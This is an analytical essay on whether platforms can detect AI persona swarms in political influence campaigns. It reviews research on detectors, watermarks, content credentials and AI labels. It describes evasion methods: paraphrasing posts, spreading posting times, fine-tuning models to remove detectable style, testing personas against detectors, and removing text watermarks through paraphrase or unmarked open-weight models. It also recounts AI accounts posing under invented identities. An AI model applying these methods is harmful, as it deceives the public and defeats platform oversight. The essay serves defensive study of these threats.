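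## Does detection still work when the swarm adapts to it?

An operator who knows which behaviour a detector measures can usually change it, and a language model makes many such changes very easy. A swarm's purpose and its posting record are harder to change. A swarm hired to defeat the flood tax must eventually campaign against it, and a persona meant to win the anglers' trust must post among them for months, which leaves a long record. Schroeder and colleagues call the contest between detection and evasion a persistent arms race, and the defender's chances depend on how much the swarm's purpose and records reveal.

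### Which signals disappear?

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tried older detectors on the campaigns they planted among real Telegram channels. A detector of identical posts worked perfectly when the channels copied the same text, but its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53, no better than guessing, when each channel posted its own paraphrase. A detector of simultaneous posting scored 0.95 to 0.97 when channels posted within five minutes of each other, but 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours. Matching links worked perfectly, but only when the posts contained links.

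Shared vocabulary stayed detectable for longer. A detector that compared words still scored 0.86 to 0.93 against paraphrased stories about invented organisations, probably because the organisations' names had to recur. It scored 0.74 to 0.80 against vaguer stories that named nobody, and 0.63 against a campaign with only five channels.

The operator loses little by making these changes, because the posts never had to match to influence readers. But a swarm that spreads its posts out over time may lose some visibility, because a burst of posts can push a subject up the town's feeds.

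Openness about detectors could help swarms adapt faster. Schroeder and colleagues want outsiders to audit the detectors, and an auditor needs to know what a detector measures. An operator with the same knowledge could test personas against the detector before using them. Platforms could let auditors run tests without publishing the exact thresholds, but operators would still learn something from seeing which of their accounts are removed.

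### What does a long record give away?

A persona would be impossible to detect if it posted exactly as a randomly chosen resident does, with the same subjects, opinions and hours. But thirty such personas would barely change the balance of opinion in the river town. To help the landowner, their posts must differ from other people's on average, even if no single post looks odd.

Suppose half of residents' posts about council spending lean against the tax, and 55 per cent of a persona's do. For a yes-or-no measure like this, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 0.5, so the gap of 0.05 is 0.1 standard deviations. A detector that is shown one post by the persona and one by a resident, and picks the likelier fake, will be right about 53 per cent of the time.

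Averaging many posts helps because random variation cancels out and the lean remains. The spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of posts, so over 400 posts it is a twentieth of the spread of a single post. The same lean then amounts to 2 standard deviations, and the detector ranks the pair correctly 92 per cent of the time. In general, the chance of a correct ranking is Φ(*d*√(*n*/2)), where *d* is the difference for one post in standard deviations, *n* is the number of posts, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below *x*.

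| Posts averaged per account | Chance of ranking the persona above a genuine user | Personas caught if the detector wrongly flags 1 genuine user in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | about 0.01% |
| 100 | 76% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 92% | 4% |
| 900 | 98% | 24% |
| 2,500 | over 99.9% | 90% |

A good ranking is therefore not enough to justify a flag. Personas are rare, so a platform can tolerate very few false positives. At the standard in the last column, 400 posts would expose only one persona in 25. Catching 90 per cent of personas would take about 2,500 posts, or nearly seven years at one post a day.

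Even these figures overstate how well detection works, because they treat each post as independent of the others. A resident who dislikes the tax in March will probably dislike it in April, so her opinion does not average out over 400 posts. If just 5 per cent of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people, the chance of ranking the persona correctly after 400 posts drops from 92 to 62 per cent, and no number of extra posts would raise it above 62.

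For opinions about a tax, the lasting share is surely much larger than 5 per cent. The swarm has to push in one direction, which leaves a trace, but residents who sincerely oppose the tax leave the same trace because they want the same outcome as the landowner. A lean against the tax therefore mainly separates opponents from supporters.

Comparing groups of accounts solves part of the problem, because individual habits average out. If a moderator averaged 400 posts from each of thirty personas and did the same for thirty unrelated residents, the chance of telling the two groups apart would recover from 62 to about 95 per cent. But the moderator would first have to know which thirty accounts to group, which is what coordination detection is meant to find out. Averaging would also make thirty people in a real campaign stand out, because they share habits as well as views.

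New accounts have few posts to examine. After ten posts, the chance of a correct ranking is 59 per cent, even if the posts are independent. After three months at two posts a day, the bus driver has about 180 posts, and the chance is 83 per cent. An operator could keep replacing old personas with new ones, but would pay for new accounts and lose the standing the old ones had earned among the anglers.

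The calculation also assumes that the platform knows which feature to measure. Suppose a detector tracks 1,000 unrelated features of each account, and personas differ from people in only one of them, by 2 standard deviations over 400 posts. Any genuine account will have about 23 features at least that far above average by chance. To learn which feature matters, the platform needs examples of earlier personas, and the next swarm may differ from people in some other way.

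### Can a detector tell that a machine wrote the post?

Machine-written text is one candidate for that feature. It is weaker evidence than it once was, because many genuine users now use chatbots to draft or polish their posts. But a detector that reliably recognised generated text would at least show an investigator which accounts to look at.

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) summarises two theoretical results that limit what any such detector can achieve. Both depend on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing, which is 0 when the two sources are equally likely to produce any given text and 1 when they never produce the same text. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues proved in 2023 that no detector can have an AUC above ½ + TV − TV²/2. If models learn to write exactly as people do, TV is 0 and the best possible detector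 does no better than chance.

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in the same year that if the two distributions differ at all, detection remains possible when the detector has enough text. The amount needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so when a model's distance from human writing halves, the detector needs about four times as much text.

The river-town figures show that the two results are compatible. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations corresponds to a TV of about 0.04, which caps the AUC for a single post at 0.54. For the average of 400 independent posts, TV is 0.68 and the cap rises to 0.95. The detector in the example reached 0.53 and 0.92, so a better one could have gained little. These limits apply only to the evidence a detector looks at, and even perfectly human prose doesn't hide when an account posted or whom it replied to.

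Accuracy on short posts depends heavily on whether the detector was built with access to the model that wrote them. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 posts on eleven disputed subjects, such as Brexit and abortion, as they thought a moderately skilled propagandist would. A detector trained on examples from the same source recognised posts from standard models with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary tweets, a process called fine-tuning that cost at most $26 per model. The researchers expect a real attacker to keep such a model private, and off-the-shelf detectors did particularly badly without access to it. Human readers did no better. In a study with 250 participants, those who judged posts from a fine-tuned model were right 54 per cent of the time.

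Dawkins and colleagues also measured which habits distinguished the models' tweets from human ones. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every generated tweet had more emojis than every human one, the standard GPT-4o model scored 0.92. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.05. For hashtags, the score went from 0.26 to −0.29, which means the model went from using more hashtags than humans to using fewer. A detector that had learned to treat extra hashtags as a sign of AI would then have flagged human tweets more often than generated ones.

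*CrisisFake* (2026) similarly warns that detection cues that work on essays and news may be "weak, reversed, or confounded" in posts written during disasters.

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare for such imitation by producing it themselves. Menczer is again a co-author. They took real Reddit and Telegram users, had one model describe each user's character from past messages, and had others write what that user might have said in a given thread. This produced 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages in 17 languages. Existing detectors, given one message at a time, reached an AUC of 0.60 to 0.70, while the best detectors trained on the new pairs reached 0.96 to 0.97. But those same detectors reached only about 0.72 on posts from a real botnet that the researchers had held back.

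An AUC of 0.72 would still be useful if errors cancelled out over many posts. If the posts were independent, averaging the scores of ten from each account would raise the AUC to about 0.97. The botnet also provides evidence on whether averaging works that well.

### What has happened outside the laboratory?

Yang and Menczer found this botnet, which they named fox8, because its operator was careless. Chatbots of the time often refused forbidden requests with a stock phrase beginning "as an AI language model", and some accounts posted these refusals without anyone noticing. The researchers searched Twitter for the phrase from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts. Most were probably people quoting a chatbot, since 76 of a sample of 100 that the researchers checked by hand looked human. But some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three dubious news sites. The researchers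 then searched for accounts that linked to those sites and found 1,140, most of them devoted to cryptocurrency.

Individually, the accounts looked ordinary, with stolen selfies, a mixture of posts and replies, and an average of 74 followers. Botometer, which scores individual accounts, identified almost none of them as bots. They were much easier to spot as a group, because they shared websites and hashtags and followed one another in a dense, suspiciously even pattern. Any two of them were also about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from a comparison group that had discussed AI.

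Yang and Menczer then ran each account's tweets through a text classifier that OpenAI offered at the time, and averaged the scores. On a set of 1,140 bots and 1,140 humans, the best threshold gave an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines the share of bots a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, or 41 per cent. When Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious.

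Short texts caused many of the errors. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60, above the threshold of 52.7, so a person who had posted little else looked like a machine. Average scores also varied far more among the human accounts than among the bots, with standard deviations of 9.7 and 2.6. Having few posts per account explains some of that variation, but lasting differences between people would also produce it, and more posts would not remove those differences. OpenAI later withdrew the classifier because it was unreliable.

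Fox8 therefore supports both sides. The network's behaviour exposed it when its text did not, but investigators only knew where to look because of a mistake that a simple filter would have prevented. More careful operators are missing from the evidence, and Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg".

An experiment on Reddit suggests that more careful accounts can escape users' notice. From November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months. Some claimed invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers, no user voiced suspicion that an AI was writing the comments. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers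 told them afterwards, and made it public in April 2025.

The researchers reported in a draft, which they chose not to publish after the outcry, that the AI comments changed people's stated views several times as often as human comments did. The forum's members had asked for counter-arguments, so that figure is weak evidence about readers who are looking for news of the river. The experiment was also only a partial test of detection. Readers missed the accounts, but Reddit's chief legal officer said that the company had caught many of them. The accounts hid machine writing and false identities well, but they argued about whatever members had posted, so there was no shared goal for a coordination detector to find.

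### What if the accounts belong to real people?

Each check considered so far looks for something false in the account or the text. In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) describe cyborg propaganda, a kind of campaign in which the accounts are genuine. Verified people post messages under their own names, but an AI system writes the messages to serve a central plan. Schroeder, Marcus and van der Linden are among the paper's co-authors.

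In such a campaign, an organiser enters an instruction in an app, such as to oppose a tax bill. A language model turns it into thousands of different messages, each fitted to one participant's background and writing style. Participants receive a notification, approve their message and post it. The system then tracks the reactions and adjusts the next instruction. The forty residents the landowner pays would fit this description if an app supplied their opinions.

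Commercial tools for parts of this already exist. Rory White, another co-author, documented the marketing of LogiVote, a platform that writes a different comment for each user to post, and confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Until 2022, an older app, Act.IL, organised volunteers to spread political messages. For several other products, Kunst and colleagues rely on sales material, which they treat as evidence of what the sellers offer, not of what customers have done. None of this evidence shows that the campaigns changed opinions.

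The long-record argument is much weaker against such accounts. Suppose 40 of a resident's 400 posts come from the app, while she writes the other 360 herself and her own friends reply to them. If each app post differs from a human post by the same 0.1 standard deviations, the average over all 400 differs by only a tenth as much as it would if they all came from the app. The chance of ranking the resident above an uninvolved neighbour then drops from 92 to 56 per cent.

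A detector could still flag that forty people took up the school budget on one evening, but the platform would then have to decide whether they had done anything wrong. Kunst and colleagues take the case for such tools seriously. People may join because they agree with the cause and would go unheard alone, much as workers join a union, and an app can help someone who struggles to write. But they argue that this case holds only if poor groups can use the tools on similar terms to rich ones, participants can see who is behind an instruction and who pays for it, participants can really change the text, and the organiser answers for the campaign as other political spenders do. In their view, the commercial systems fail all four conditions.

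They argue that the deception comes from the hidden organiser, who makes one plan look like many independent opinions. If that is right, better analysis of posts will not settle these cases, because the deciding evidence is in the organiser's payments and instructions. Kunst and colleagues point out that the companies involved sell openly and recruit through app stores, which makes them easier to find than a covert botnet.

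### Could simulated swarms prepare detectors for real ones?

Schroeder and colleagues propose testing detectors on simulated swarms. Researchers would build an artificial social network that copies a real platform's connections, posting rhythm and ranking system. They would release AI agents into it with a goal, run detectors on the traces the agents leave and adjust whatever failed. As with the channels planted on Telegram, they would know exactly which accounts belonged to the swarm. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that simulation may be the only reliable way to see how swarms behave, since defenders can't inspect an attacker's system.

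Such a simulation can first test whether agents with a common goal start to resemble each other without being ordered to. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 10 campaigners among 40 ordinary users, all simulated by the same language model. The campaigners had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. In one version they knew only the goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in the last they met every five rounds to agree on a strategy. Each version ran three times, for 50 rounds each time.

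| | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint strategy | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts (1 = identical meaning) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared (1 = complete) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares that went to fellow campaigners | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

Even campaigners who didn't know one another were far more alike than ordinary users, which supports the claim that a shared purpose leaves a trace. But the result offers limited reassurance, because all the campaigners had received nearly the same instructions, including one hashtag to spread, and nobody had asked them to avoid resembling each other. Orlando and colleagues did not test a detector. They note that 50 agents is a small number and that another model might behave differently.

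Other researchers have simulated bots to test detectors that judge one account at a time. Boyu Qiao and colleagues (2025) built BotSim, a virtual network in which AI-driven bots mix with human users. Antonakaki and Ioannidis cite its main finding, that detectors trained on older collections of bots are less accurate on the new ones. This confirms that training data go out of date, but it doesn't show how well a detector that looks for coordination would do.

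*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole campaigns on a much larger scale. Schroeder and Kunst are co-authors, so this is the nearest thing to a prototype of the *Science* proposal. A hidden manager guides the swarm through ten phases, from studying the population to revising the plan. In the main experiments, 1,000 campaign accounts targeted 10,000 simulated civilians, and each run had a matching run without the campaign. The researchers repeated every comparison 13 times. They also completed one run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts to show that the system could operate at that scale.

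The campaigns moved opinion in the intended direction. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13 more than without the campaign, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 more. But these shifts result largely from the rule the researchers chose, under which a campaign that reaches people changes their opinions. Another language model rates how persuasive each post is, and a formula multiplies the rating by factors such as the civilian's trust in the source and how often the civilian has seen the post. Olejnik and colleagues say that the figures do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

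IO Factory is useful for detection because its records connect each public post to the private guidance behind it and to the civilians who saw it. Investigators of real campaigns usually lack this information. Olejnik and colleagues have not yet used the records to test a detector, and they list platform moderation among the defences still to be added.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested detectors inside a simulation, and all of them failed. Besides planting campaigns among real messages, they built a copy of the Telegram network in which a language model simulated 100 channels, each based on a real channel's posts from March to May 2025. They compared the copy with what the real channels did from June to August. A war between Iran and Israel broke out in that period, and the simulation included no advance information about it. The model was given real messages from official sources and generated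 the channels' reactions without a script.

The copy's daily volume of messages about the region's conflicts closely followed the real volume, with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model that posted more whenever official sources did. The copy was quite inaccurate in other respects.

| | Real channels | Simulated channels |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in conflict messages on the first day of the war | 10.6 times | 2.2 times |
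| Share of all messages that concerned the conflicts | 27% | 52% |
| Most channels that forwarded the same post | 6 | 12 |
| Typical coordination score of an innocent channel | 0.14 | 6.1 |

The last row, measured over a week in July, shows why the detectors failed. The simulated channels all reacted to the same news in the same model's style, so innocent channels looked about 40 times as coordinated as they do in reality. A detector that compared meanings had found one paraphrased campaign perfectly among real messages. In the simulated copy, its AUC for the same kind of campaign was about 0.6, and it had to flag more than half of the innocent channels to catch 80 per cent of the campaign's. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts in the copy, which diluted the signal, but the researchers judged the similarity among innocent channels to be the larger cause.

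An engineer who trusted that simulation would have discarded a working detector. Or the engineer might have seen innocent channels score around 6 and raised the threshold so high that the detector missed real campaigns. Recalibrating detectors on simulated traces, as the *Science* article suggests, could make them worse unless someone first checks that the simulated public is as varied as the real one.

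### Would the next attacker behave like the simulated one?

Even with a perfect background of simulated residents, researchers would have to invent the attacker. They can check simulated residents against real ones, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, but they have no confirmed swarm to compare with a simulated one. A good match with last summer's messages also shows only that the simulation resembles people who weren't trying to escape a detector. An adversary reacts to the defence, so its past behaviour is a poor guide once the defence changes. None of the coordination studies above covers campaigners who learned that a detector had caught them and then tried something else.

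Trokhymovych and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. Their imitated users were in effect simulated attackers, and the best detectors scored 0.97 against them but 0.72 against fox8. The score didn't fall only because the attacker was new. Fox8 also operated on a different platform and used an older model, and Yang and Menczer could not be sure that a machine had written every post. Still, the simulated test alone would have led people to expect far too much of those detectors.

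Simulated tests can be useful even if they don't predict the next attacker. A detector that misses a crude simulated swarm will probably miss a subtle real one, and it is better to learn that before an election. By this reasoning, failing a test is more informative than passing one, but the Telegram copy shows that even a failure can come from an unrealistic background. The most trustworthy results so far come from a simpler method, in which researchers plant an invented campaign in a copy of real messages. The background is then genuine, but the test can't capture how real people would react, because the planted posts were never published.

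Researchers could also make the invented attackers harder to anticipate. One team could build the swarm and another the detector, with each adapting to its results over several rounds. The final test should use a kind of swarm that the detector's builders have not seen. Such exercises would still cover only the strategies that the first team thought of, and they would produce practice material that an attacker might want. Antonakaki and Ioannidis published their detector code and the list of planted channels, but they withheld the campaign texts and share the program that writes them only with researchers who request it.

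## Would labelling AI-generated or suspicious posts help readers?

If a platform suspects an account but doesn't have enough evidence to remove it, it could label the account's posts and let readers judge. Different labels would tell readers different things. An AI label means that software produced at least part of the content. A content credential is a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. Schroeder and colleagues also propose an "AI shield", an optional tool that would label posts that probably belong to a swarm.

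If the persona posing as a mother posted an AI-generated picture of a leaking school roof, an AI label would show residents that software had produced it. A credential might also show which program made it and when. Neither would reveal that the contractor behind the picture also runs the retired bus driver persona. A shield label is meant to reveal that connection, and it would apply just as well if the photograph were genuine.

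### How would an AI shield work?

Schroeder and colleagues briefly describe a shield that would label posts with a high swarm-likelihood score and let readers choose whether to hide them. A wrongly flagged user would lose some readers but keep their account, so a platform could label posts on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

Very weak evidence still wouldn't be enough to justify a label, because swarm accounts are so rare that even a fairly accurate detector may put most of its labels on real people.

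To protect privacy, the paper suggests local scoring, presumably on the reader's own phone or computer, but doesn't explain how this would work. An angler's phone receives the bus driver's posts but not the mother's, so it can't compare the two. The platform would have to compare accounts across the whole network and send each account's score with its posts. The phone could then apply the cut-off its owner had chosen. That would keep the reader's choices private, but the platform would still have to analyse everyone's behaviour.

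The contractor could also install a shield, see which of the personas' posts it labelled, and change the personas' behaviour until the labels disappeared. If the whole scoring program ran on the phone, the contractor could do this offline, where the platform would not notice.

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest pooling readers' feedback anonymously and publishing it as an early warning. If many anglers flag the bus driver's account, parents could be on their guard before similar accounts reach their page. But a swarm could also file false reports, as the researchers warn, and approve its own propaganda.

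If 40 residents report the bus driver and all 300 personas report the engineer who posts flood maps, the engineer receives more than seven times as many reports. A platform could look for coordination among the people who report, since 300 complaints about one person in an evening can reveal it just as other activity can. But anonymous totals wouldn't be enough for this. The platform would have to record who reported whom, giving up some of the privacy that local scoring was supposed to protect. Proof that every report came from a different person would help, if platforms could get it without learning names.

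Honest reports may not be very accurate either. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) analyses which Twitter accounts people chose to check with the bot-scoring tool Botometer. They mainly checked ordinary, established accounts that posted about politics in English, rather than newly created ones. The checked accounts later fell silent more often than comparable accounts. People may have spotted some real bots, but they may also have checked accounts that were already in trouble for other reasons. In the river town, pooled reports would probably flag whoever argued most about the tax.

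### How does a text watermark work, and when does it fail?

To put an AI label on a post, a platform must know that a model wrote it. Detectors that judge style are unreliable on short posts, so many proposals rely on the model's developer to mark the text as the model produces it. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known method in 2023. As *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets it out, the method favours some words over others:

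1. A language model writes one token at a time, which is a word or part of a word. Before each choice, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
2. A program uses a secret key and the preceding text to select a share of the vocabulary, called γ, as favoured words. The selection changes at every step and looks random to anyone without the key.
3. The program adds a bonus to the favoured words' scores, so the model picks them more often. If only one word fits, the model can still use it.
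4. A detector that has the key reconstructs the selection at each step and counts how many of the text's words belong to it.

If γ is 0.5 and the model would otherwise choose favoured words half the time, a bonus of 0.85 raises their share to 70 per cent. A bigger bonus makes the mark easier to find but, according to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), makes the writing worse.

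In unmarked text, each word has a chance γ of being a favoured one. Among *T* words, the detector therefore expects γ*T* favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(*T*γ(1 − γ)). If it finds *g* of them, the test score is

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

When 70 per cent of a text's words are favoured, a longer text gives far stronger evidence of a watermark. A 40-word post with 28 favoured words has 8 more than the expected 20. The standard deviation is 3.16, so *z* is 2.5. A 400-word article with 280 favoured words has 80 more than expected and a standard deviation of 10, so *z* is 8. Unmarked text would reach 28 out of 40 about once in 120 tries, and 280 out of 400 less than once in a million billion.

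On a platform with a million unmarked posts of 40 words, a cut-off of 28 would therefore flag about 8,300 of them. The normal curve often used to interpret *z* would predict only about 5,700. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that this approximation gives more false positives than expected, and uses an exact test instead. If the platform checked each post against ten developers' separate keys, about 8 per cent of unmarked posts of that length would match at least one.

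Because single posts are short, a platform could pool posts from the same account. Ten 40-word posts provide 400 words, and if a marked model wrote them all, *z* would again be about 8. Pooling would also identify a resident who always uses a chatbot to tidy up her writing, so a high *z* would be evidence of AI use, not of a swarm.

Paraphrase is harder to overcome. Suppose the contractor passes the 400 words through a second, unmarked model that replaces half of them at random. If each selection depends on the previous word, the mark survives only where a word and the one before it are both unchanged, which is about a quarter of the text. The expected number of favoured words falls from 280 to 220, and *z* falls from 8 to 2. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) states the general condition that the text must contain a long enough passage close to the marked model's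 output.

An operator with an open-weight model doesn't need to paraphrase anything, because the bonus is an extra step in running the model and the operator can leave it out. About half the words will then be favoured ones by chance, and *z* will stay near 0 however many posts the platform pools. Since small open-weight models are good enough for short political posts, the contractor would lose little by using one.

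### Do platforms keep and show signed credentials?

A picture, sound or video file can carry a record of how it was made. The main standard for this is Content Credentials, from the industry group Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or AI tool records how it made the file, computes a short digital fingerprint of the content and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has altered the content or the record since it was signed.

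A valid signature shows where a file came from, but *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) notes that it doesn't show that the content is factually accurate. The engineer could use a credential to show that her photograph of the flooded high street came from her camera. A persona could attach an equally valid credential to a real photograph of an empty classroom and add a false caption about budget cuts.

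Credentials are also easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture but not the signed record, and some platforms remove the record when they process an upload. So developers also hide watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, in the image itself, where they can survive some of this processing.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested how four platforms treat such signals. In September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them to each platform that accepted the format. A day later they checked which posts the platforms had automatically labelled as AI. In a separate collection of public posts, they measured how many existing AI labels a user could see without opening the description.

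| Platform | Test uploads that received a label | Existing labels visible without a click |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 82% |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 per cent, although 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal. Every platform labelled the files from Google's Gemini. Instagram and X also labelled those from OpenAI, but TikTok and YouTube did not. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. Anyone who reposted such a file elsewhere would usually pass it on without its credential.

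These uploads came from people who had left every signal in place, so Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 ordinary posts by hand. Among the 400 they had found using words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning generated or altered images and videos that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 (33 per cent) carried a platform label. The sample is small, and the researchers probably missed the most convincing fakes because they counted only clear cases.

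Labelling seems to be improving. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that the share of AI content on TikTok without a label fell from 58 per cent in one round of data collection to 41 per cent in the next. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found that platforms now apply a larger share of the labels themselves, instead of relying on creators.

None of this helps much against a swarm that mostly writes comments, because credentials are attached to files, and text pasted into a comment box has none.

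### What do AI labels change in readers' minds?

Even an accurate label helps only if readers respond to it sensibly. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 7,579 Americans, who saw posts with misleading AI-generated images. David Rand, a co-author of the *Science* article, also worked on this study. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a reader from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. The label "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. The largest effect, 0.34, came in the second experiment from a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people.

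People who saw a label that mentioned only AI were about as likely as others to say they would share or like the post. An AI label may therefore make people doubt a picture without stopping them from sharing it.

Every post in those experiments was misleading, so the results can't show whether readers became better judges or just more suspicious. Experiments with true posts suggest they became more suspicious. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. Labelling a headline as AI-generated reduced its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether it was true or false, and even when a human had written it. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels similarly reduced belief in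 true political posts with AI-generated images.

An excerpt in The Debrief describes a result from the *Journal of Science Communication* in which disclosure made false science posts seem more credible and accurate ones less credible. This conflicts with most of the other results on false content, but supports their finding that labels can harm accurate posts.

Readers who doubt a text may also still be persuaded by its argument. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British adults a news article about a universal basic income. Compared with people who saw no label, those who saw a ChatGPT label rated the article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale and were less interested in learning about the policy, but their support for it did not differ significantly.

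*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion more directly. In the study, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after reading an argument for it. An AI model wrote every argument, but some participants were told the author was an "expert AI model", others that it was a human expert, and the rest were told nothing. On average, support rose by 9.7 points out of 100.

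The AI label changed that rise by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so it is unlikely to have removed even a fifth of the persuasion. The word "expert" may have made the AI sound more reliable than an ordinary label would, and people who hold firm views on a local tax may react differently. But if the mother asks a good question about school lunches, residents may keep thinking about it after they learn that a machine wrote it.

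### Do posts without a label gain credibility?

Platforms won't label everything, so readers may assume that unlabelled posts are genuine. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label. Labelled images lost about 0.27 standard deviations of perceived authenticity, and unlabelled images gained about a fifth as much. In the experiments with 11,044 people, partial labelling also made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

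If a label lowers a fake's credibility by 0.27 and its absence raises it by 0.054, a platform would have to label more than one fake in six to reduce their average credibility, and labelling fewer would increase it. At the 33 per cent that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes, the average would fall by about 0.05. But unlabelled posts would probably gain less if people seldom saw a label, so one in six is only a rough estimate.

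Labelling AI images can make false claims without them more believable. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the European Union and the United States to judge news posts with true or false claims and real or AI-generated images. When a false claim came with an AI image, people correctly rejected it 84.9 per cent of the time if the image had a label and 82.1 per cent if it didn't. But people who saw labels in their feed became more likely to believe false claims with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images.

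Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The score on the study's measure of that ability, where 0 means guessing, fell from 0.47 to 0.41, which is equivalent to picking the true claim out of a pair 61 per cent of the time instead of 63. The drop was only just statistically significant, but there was no sign of the improvement that advocates of labelling hope for. Participants who saw a feed in which some of the labelling was wrong kept relying on the labels.

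Better wording may solve some of these problems. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) reports that people found more detailed labels clearer and more trustworthy, and engaged with posts as much as before. LeeYouk built a feed in which creators disclose which part of an image AI changed and why. The 15 viewers who tried it used this information, but liking the disclosure did not always make them trust the content.

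Creators also have reasons to avoid labels. One person LeeYouk interviewed had used AI to adapt magazine images to a layout and didn't disclose it because the changes seemed too minor to count. They also worried that a label would make viewers assume the whole post was artificial and scroll past. Copenhagen Business School reports research in which labels reduced engagement. If honest users don't label their posts for such reasons, a missing label is even weaker evidence that a person did the work.

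### Has anyone tested a swarm label?

No published experiment appears to have tested a label that marks a post as probably part of a swarm. The closest evidence comes from warnings about false posts. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compares warnings from a platform, other users, fact-checkers and an AI tool. All of them reduced trust in false information, and the AI tool's warnings worked slightly better than the rest. The AI tool's warnings worked particularly well with people who distrust news organisations, who might otherwise dismiss a warning as biased.

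Another experiment, in *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024), is closer to a shield in one respect, because some of its labels gave the way a post had spread as the reason for the warning. But the researchers labelled only false posts. A shield would often have to label true statements or reasonable questions, on the grounds that their author isn't who he seems to be.

The experiments on AI labels also measure the wrong outcome for this purpose. They test whether people believe a claim or an image, whereas synthetic consensus misleads people about how many others hold an opinion. Pawelczyk and colleagues removed likes and comments from their posts to stop popularity from affecting the answers. That was sensible for their question, but it left out the effect of fake popularity, which is a swarm's main tool.

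A useful test would show volunteers a whole discussion of the flood tax, with perhaps twenty comments, twelve of them from personas. The shield would label some of the personas, miss others and wrongly label one or two real opponents. Researchers would then ask the volunteers to estimate what share of the town opposes the tax, and check whether their estimates were more accurate than those of people without a shield. They would also need to ask the volunteers what they thought of the real opponents the shield had labelled.

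The personas that the shield missed could be the bigger problem. In the earlier example of personas that lean only slightly against the tax, a cautious detector caught 4 per cent of them after 400 posts. If the shield caught the same share, it would label 12 of the contractor's 300 accounts. The other 288, left unlabelled, might then look a little more genuine to people using the shield.

### What does the law require?

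Governments have mostly legislated for labels that disclose AI use. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. People and organisations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes and any AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

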